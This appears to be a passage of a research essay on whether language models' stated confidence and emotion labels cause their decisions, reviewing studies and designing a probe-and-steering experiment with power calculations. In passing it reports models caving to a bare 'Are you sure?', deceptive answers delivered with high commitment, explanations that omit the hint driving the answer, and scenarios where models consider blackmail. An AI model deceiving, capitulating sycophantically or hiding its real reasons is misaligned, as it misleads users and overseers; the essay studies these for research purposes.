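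The researchers tried all four options for every question, so the models hadn't chosen most of the answers that appeared as theirs. The rise therefore can't depend on a trace of how the model reached the answer. It seems to come from where the answer appears in the conversation.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model how confident it is. This improved calibration, but three quarters of the tested answers were wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have helped. The gain may be smaller for answers that models choose themselves, which are right much more often.

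The same thing can happen with answers that a model has actually chosen. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Gemma 3 12B picked the latitude of a city from two options. It then answered again with its first answer either visible or hidden, and with advice supposedly from another model of known accuracy. Gemma changed its mind 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. Seeing its first answer raised Gemma's confidence in that answer by 0.21 on average, although the answer contained no new information about the city.

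In a simpler task, Gemma had to choose which of two numbers was even. It changed a visible answer 74.5% of the time when the researchers had replaced it with the wrong one and 8.8% of the time when they had left the correct answer in place, so it wasn't just copying what it saw.

This study measured log-probability confidence, the kind that tracked correctness best in Kumaran's study, so commitment can affect log-probabilities too. Kumaran's measure avoids this effect because it is taken before the model's context contains an answer. If GPT-4.1 wrote STOP before its confidence score in the slot-machine game, having STOP in its context may have raised the score.

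### When someone disagrees

One might expect a model that becomes more confident on seeing its answer to resist criticism. Gemma did resist it more when the answer was visible, but it still gave opposing advice too much weight. Suppose a model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other option. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63,

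and it should keep its answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.6 times as far as it should have. In this example, that would take it down to about 0.36, and the model would switch. Supporting advice moved Gemma's confidence by only about 10% more than it should have.

Gemma sometimes switched its answer even when it was told that the adviser was right only 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. With its initial answer hidden, it switched in about half of the cases where its initial confidence was 0.77. Across all levels of adviser accuracy, Gemma switched after opposing advice 85% of the time when its initial answer was hidden and 39% of the time when it was visible.

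Being ready to give an answer is thus different from being ready to defend it. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026) describes a case closer to ordinary use, in which models recommended a price and were then given a different suggestion. After a single "Are you sure?", Claude often dropped a well-argued recommendation and adopted the suggested price, even when it was implausible. ChatGPT revised its recommendations more cautiously.

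*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) uses "commitment" in this second sense, to mean how strongly a model stands behind an answer and would defend it if challenged. The paper distinguishes commitment from the model's belief that the answer is true, because a model can present a misleading claim convincingly while reporting little belief in it when asked. Readers preferred deceptive answers more often when those answers showed more commitment.

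Reading a model's activations instead of asking for its confidence doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In the conversations *Not One Belief* examines, a probe for truth in Qwen2.5-7B moved with whichever answer the model kept.

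## What experiment would tell a cause from an after-the-fact label?

Dubedy's data can't show whether emotion labels influence a model's bets, but one person could find out with an open model and a few thousand short replies.

### One decision per history

The experimenter gives the model one of Dubedy's personas and switches off written reasoning, so that it writes only the fields the prompt asks for. The experimenter simulates many sessions beforehand, cuts each one off at a random round, and shows the model the balance, bets and results up to that point. The model then makes one decision from each history. The histories leave out earlier emotion labels, because those could influence the decision too.

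Live sessions would bias the comparison. If asking for an emotion makes the model stop more often, the sessions that still reach round ten will be an unusual selection, with different balances from those in the other groups. Fixed histories avoid this by putting every group in the same kind of situation.

Within each persona, the experimenter assigns each history at random to one of four arms (the groups being compared) or to a control.

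| Arm | What the reply contains, in order |
|---|---|
| Decision first | PLAY or STOP, then an emotion from Dubedy's list |
| Label first | An emotion, then PLAY or STOP |
| No label | PLAY or STOP only |
| Fixed label | CAUTIOUS or CURIOUS, written by the experimenter, then PLAY or STOP |
| Control: neutral question | The machine's colour, then PLAY or STOP |

The fixed-label arm uses the same prompt as the label-first arm, but the experimenter prefills the first field. Each word needs a full-sized group, which makes six groups in all.

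For the neutral question, every prompt mentions the colour of the machine, and the control asks the model to repeat it. The colour should take up as many tokens as an emotion label and go in the same place. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) shows why the place matters. Models chose between several candidates and said what was missing from a rival's profile. Rastogi then added sentences to the profiles and asked again. The clearest result was that the same irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when added to that rival's profile than when added to the profile of a candidate the model hadn't mentioned.

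The no-label arm has a precedent in research on people. According to *Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?*, behavioural scientists first introduced control groups about a century ago because testing people beforehand changed how they behaved.

### What each explanation predicts

If the label is a post-hoc description, the model produces an emotion word that fits its persona and the decision it has made or is likely to make, and the word doesn't affect that decision. If the written label acts as a prompt, it changes the decision that follows, as any other word in the context might. If an internal state causes both, something like caution in the activations affects the label and the decision separately, and the written word has no effect of its own.

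| Measurement | Post-hoc description | Label acts as a prompt | Internal state drives both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLAY after a fixed CAUTIOUS, compared with a fixed CURIOUS | Same | Less often | Same |
| PLAY with the label first, compared with the neutral question first | Same | Probably different | Same |
| PLAY with the decision first, compared with no label | Same | Same | Same |
| Model's own label goes with its decision when the label comes first | Yes | Yes | Yes |
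| Caution probe, read before the question | Need not predict the label | Need not predict the label | Predicts label and decision |
| PLAY under steering towards caution, with no label | Same | Same | Less often |
| Label under steering towards caution, with the decision held fixed | Same | No prediction | CAUTIOUS more often |

The first row is the best test of whether the label acts as a prompt, because each history gets a randomly chosen word. The second row is less reliable because CAUTIOUS might reduce betting in some histories while CURIOUS increases it in others, leaving the overall rate unchanged. The experimenter should also state the expected direction in advance and count only changes in that direction, much as *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) counts only answers that switch to a target chosen beforehand.

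A difference in the third row would mean that asking a model for an emotion changes its decision even when the label comes too late to affect it. That could explain some of the extra punishment that Liu and colleagues found when they asked models about their feelings.

The first four rows can't distinguish a post-hoc description from an internal state that drives both the decision and the label, because the two explanations make identical predictions. They also can't rule out a mixture, in which a cautious state influences the decision and the word CAUTIOUS then influences it too.

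In another behavioural test, the experimenter could write PLAY or STOP for the model and then let it choose the emotion label. If the label changes with the written decision, the model is at least partly fitting the emotion to the decision. Shkolnikov found something similar in the secret-number game, where the model's explanations followed whichever choice it had made. When the context had already supplied a secret choice and a reason for it, the model gave that reason. But a label that follows the written decision could still depend partly on an earlier state, so this test doesn't replace examining the activations.

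### Reading and changing the state

The prompt should present the game history first and the instructions for the reply afterwards. The text and activations are then identical in every arm of the experiment up to the end of the history, so a single probe reading at that point can be used for every arm. That reading also comes before any question that might disturb the model's state, which was the problem Martorell and Bianchi found with readings taken after a question. The probe can be built from text about cautious and reckless people. It is informative only if it predicts the label and the decision better than the balance and the run of wins and losses do.

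Next, the experimenter steers the model by adding the caution direction only while it reads the history, stopping before the reply instructions. Adding the direction later could simply make the word CAUTIOUS more likely.

The last two rows of the table need separate runs. In one, the reply contains no label, so a fall in betting can't have come through a written emotion. In the other, the decision is fixed at, say, PLAY, so a change in the label can't have come through a changed decision. If steering reduces betting but doesn't affect the label, a cautious state influences the choice and the label doesn't reflect it. If steering affects only the label, the label reflects something that plays no detectable part in the choice.

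Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, sets out how strict the controls for such a test should be. The study asked whether models explain an answer by reusing the information that produced it. A hint naming a wrong option made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but in three of the four models tested, fewer than 2% of explanations mentioned the hint. Eftekharizadeh kept the answer fixed and edited the activations behind it to see whether this changed what the model was about to write in its explanation.

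In one model, a direction fitted to the hint had a larger effect than a random direction. A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled hint labels reproduced 61% to 76% of that effect, so most of it did not depend on which option the hint named. Many researchers would have accepted the comparison with a random direction as proof.

The equivalent control for the slot machine is to shuffle the tags "cautious" and "reckless" among the texts, build a new direction, and steer with it at the same strength. Eftekharizadeh counts an effect as specific only if the control produces less than half of it, even at the top of the 95% confidence interval for that share. The sizes of the edits also need checking, because removing a direction changes the activations by however much of it they contained, and that amount varies between directions. Scaling each direction to length 1 and adding the same multiple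 of each avoids this.

If steering fails, the right conclusion is what Eftekharizadeh calls "not established", because the model might represent caution at another layer or in a form that a single direction can't capture.

### How many decisions it takes

In Dubedy's data, the Middle persona played in 1,026 of 1,175 rounds, or 87%. Suppose the usual rate is 85% and the experimenter wants to detect a fall to 75%. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a formula for the number of decisions needed in each group:

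*n* = [*z*₁√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + *z*₂√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and *p̄* is their average. For a test at the 5% level, *z*₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, *z*₂ is 0.84. This gives

*n* = [1.96 × √0.32 + 0.84 × √0.315]² / 0.01 ≈ 250.

Six groups of 250 replies make 1,500 per persona and 4,500 for all three, fewer than the 6,950 rounds Dubedy recorded. Detecting a fall of only five points, from 85% to 80%, takes about 900 replies per group. Making three main comparisons, each with a threshold of 5%/3, raises the original requirement from 250 to about 334 per group.

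Whole sessions would be much less efficient, because rounds in the same session resemble one another. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the standard correction, which multiplies the sample by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of rounds per session and *ρ* is the correlation between rounds in the same session. The Poor persona averaged about 37 rounds. Dubedy doesn't report *ρ*, but if it were 0.3, the multiplier would be 1 + 36 × 0.3 = 11.8. Each group would then need about 2,950 decisions instead of 250. Sessions also varied in length, with a standard deviation of 15.5 rounds, and allowing for that raises the multiplier to about 13.8. Taking one decision from each independent history avoids the problem.

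Unlike a person, a model can also face the same history in every arm without remembering the others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends such paired comparisons. If decisions on the same history correlated 0.5 between two arms, about 125 histories would be enough. Repeated answers about one history can't replace new histories, so they should count only as an average for that history. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, just to reduce noise. At a temperature of zero, a model that plays a given history 85% of the time would play it every time, and a fall to 75% would not show.

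If the reports are labels added afterwards, the two arms shouldn't differ, but a non-significant result isn't enough to support that. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends testing whether the data rule out every difference large enough to matter. If two arms of 250 decisions each both play 85% of the time, the test's 90% confidence interval extends just over 5 percentage points either side of zero, which rules out a ten-point effect but not a five-point one. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a five-point effect when there is truly no difference, each arm needs about 870 decisions.

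### Two questions about confidence

After the decision, the experimenter can use separate copies of the conversation to ask the two confidence questions proposed earlier, one about the machine and one about the choice. *Confidence modulates exploration and exploitation in value-based learning* describes experiments that made the same distinction with people. Participants sometimes rated their confidence in a lottery's value, and at other times their confidence in the accuracy of their choice between two lotteries.

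People may give similar confidence ratings even when they are asked about different things. Solopchuk and Dayan (2025), in *Multifaceted confidence in exploratory choice*, asked 250 people how confident they were that a choice would bring more immediate reward, or more reward in total. Solopchuk and Dayan expected the two ratings to differ after people gave up an immediate gain to explore, but found no difference. The question about the choice therefore has to specify what counts as right.

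Changing the payout would show whether a model distinguishes confidence in its choice from confidence about the machine's win rate. After 50 wins in 100 spins, PLAY and STOP are equally likely to be right if the machine pays double. If it pays triple, a bet is profitable on average whenever the win rate is above one third, and the probability that PLAY is right rises above 0.999. The evidence about the win rate is the same in both cases, so confidence in the choice should rise sharply and confidence about the win rate should not change. If both scores rise together, the model is reporting the same kind of confidence for both.

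### Mistakes that would spoil the result

Pooling the personas would hide effects, even though random assignment stops the persona from confounding comparisons between arms. The Poor persona almost always played and the Rich persona usually stopped, so a label has little room to change either one's decisions. If a label lowered only the Middle persona's rate of playing by ten points, the pooled rate would fall by about three points with groups of equal size. Pooling would also let the persona confound any comparison based on labels the model chose itself. A small pilot could find histories on which the Rich and Poor personas sometimes play and sometimes stop.

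The experiment has to measure whether the model chooses PLAY or STOP, or what share of its balance it bets. RISK_SEEKING is unsuitable as the outcome because it is another self-report, which an emotion label could change without changing the model's bets.

The effect of a fixed label can also differ from the effect labels normally have. If the model writes nothing before the label, it continues from the same activations whether it chose CURIOUS or the experimenter wrote it, so a fixed label isn't artificial in itself. But the experimenter puts the word into histories where the model would hardly ever have chosen it, since Dubedy's Middle persona was CURIOUS in only about 5% of rounds. Suppose the model plays 90% of the time after a fixed CURIOUS and 75% after a fixed CAUTIOUS. If the same gap holds in the 5% of histories where the model would choose CURIOUS itself, changing all of those labels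 to CAUTIOUS would lower the overall rate of play by less than one point.

The label-first arm supplies the missing information by showing which labels the model chooses in each history. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) proposes a similar combination for surveys, with some people randomly assigned to an experiment that sets the intermediate factor and others to one that lets it arise naturally.

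In longer texts, tests that insert or change words can understate or overstate the text's influence on the outcome. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) added sentences to models' reasoning in scenarios where the models might resort to blackmail. Handwritten sentences and sentences borrowed from other reasoning had little effect on the outcome, while sentences with a similar meaning that the model generated at that point had much larger effects. But in Lin and colleagues' navigation tests, changing only direction words, such as "left" to "right", made performance collapse.

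Steering a model towards one behaviour usually changes others too. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models towards about 50 behaviours each and measured the effects on 67 behaviours. On average, a steering direction significantly changed roughly 22 to 33 behaviours besides its target. Random directions had almost no effect, so comparing a caution direction with random ones wouldn't reveal its side effects.

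A caution direction might, for example, make the model more likely to end any activity. The experimenter could check this with a second game in which continuing is the safe option, such as a savings plan that the player can leave to gamble. Caution should make the model stay in the plan, whereas a general tendency to stop would make it leave.

Finally, someone should read a sample of the raw replies. In Rastogi's study, an early version of the program that extracted the models' choices made an error in 17.1% of the replies that could be checked, returning the option the model had rejected. With that error, six comparisons would have passed the significance test instead of four.
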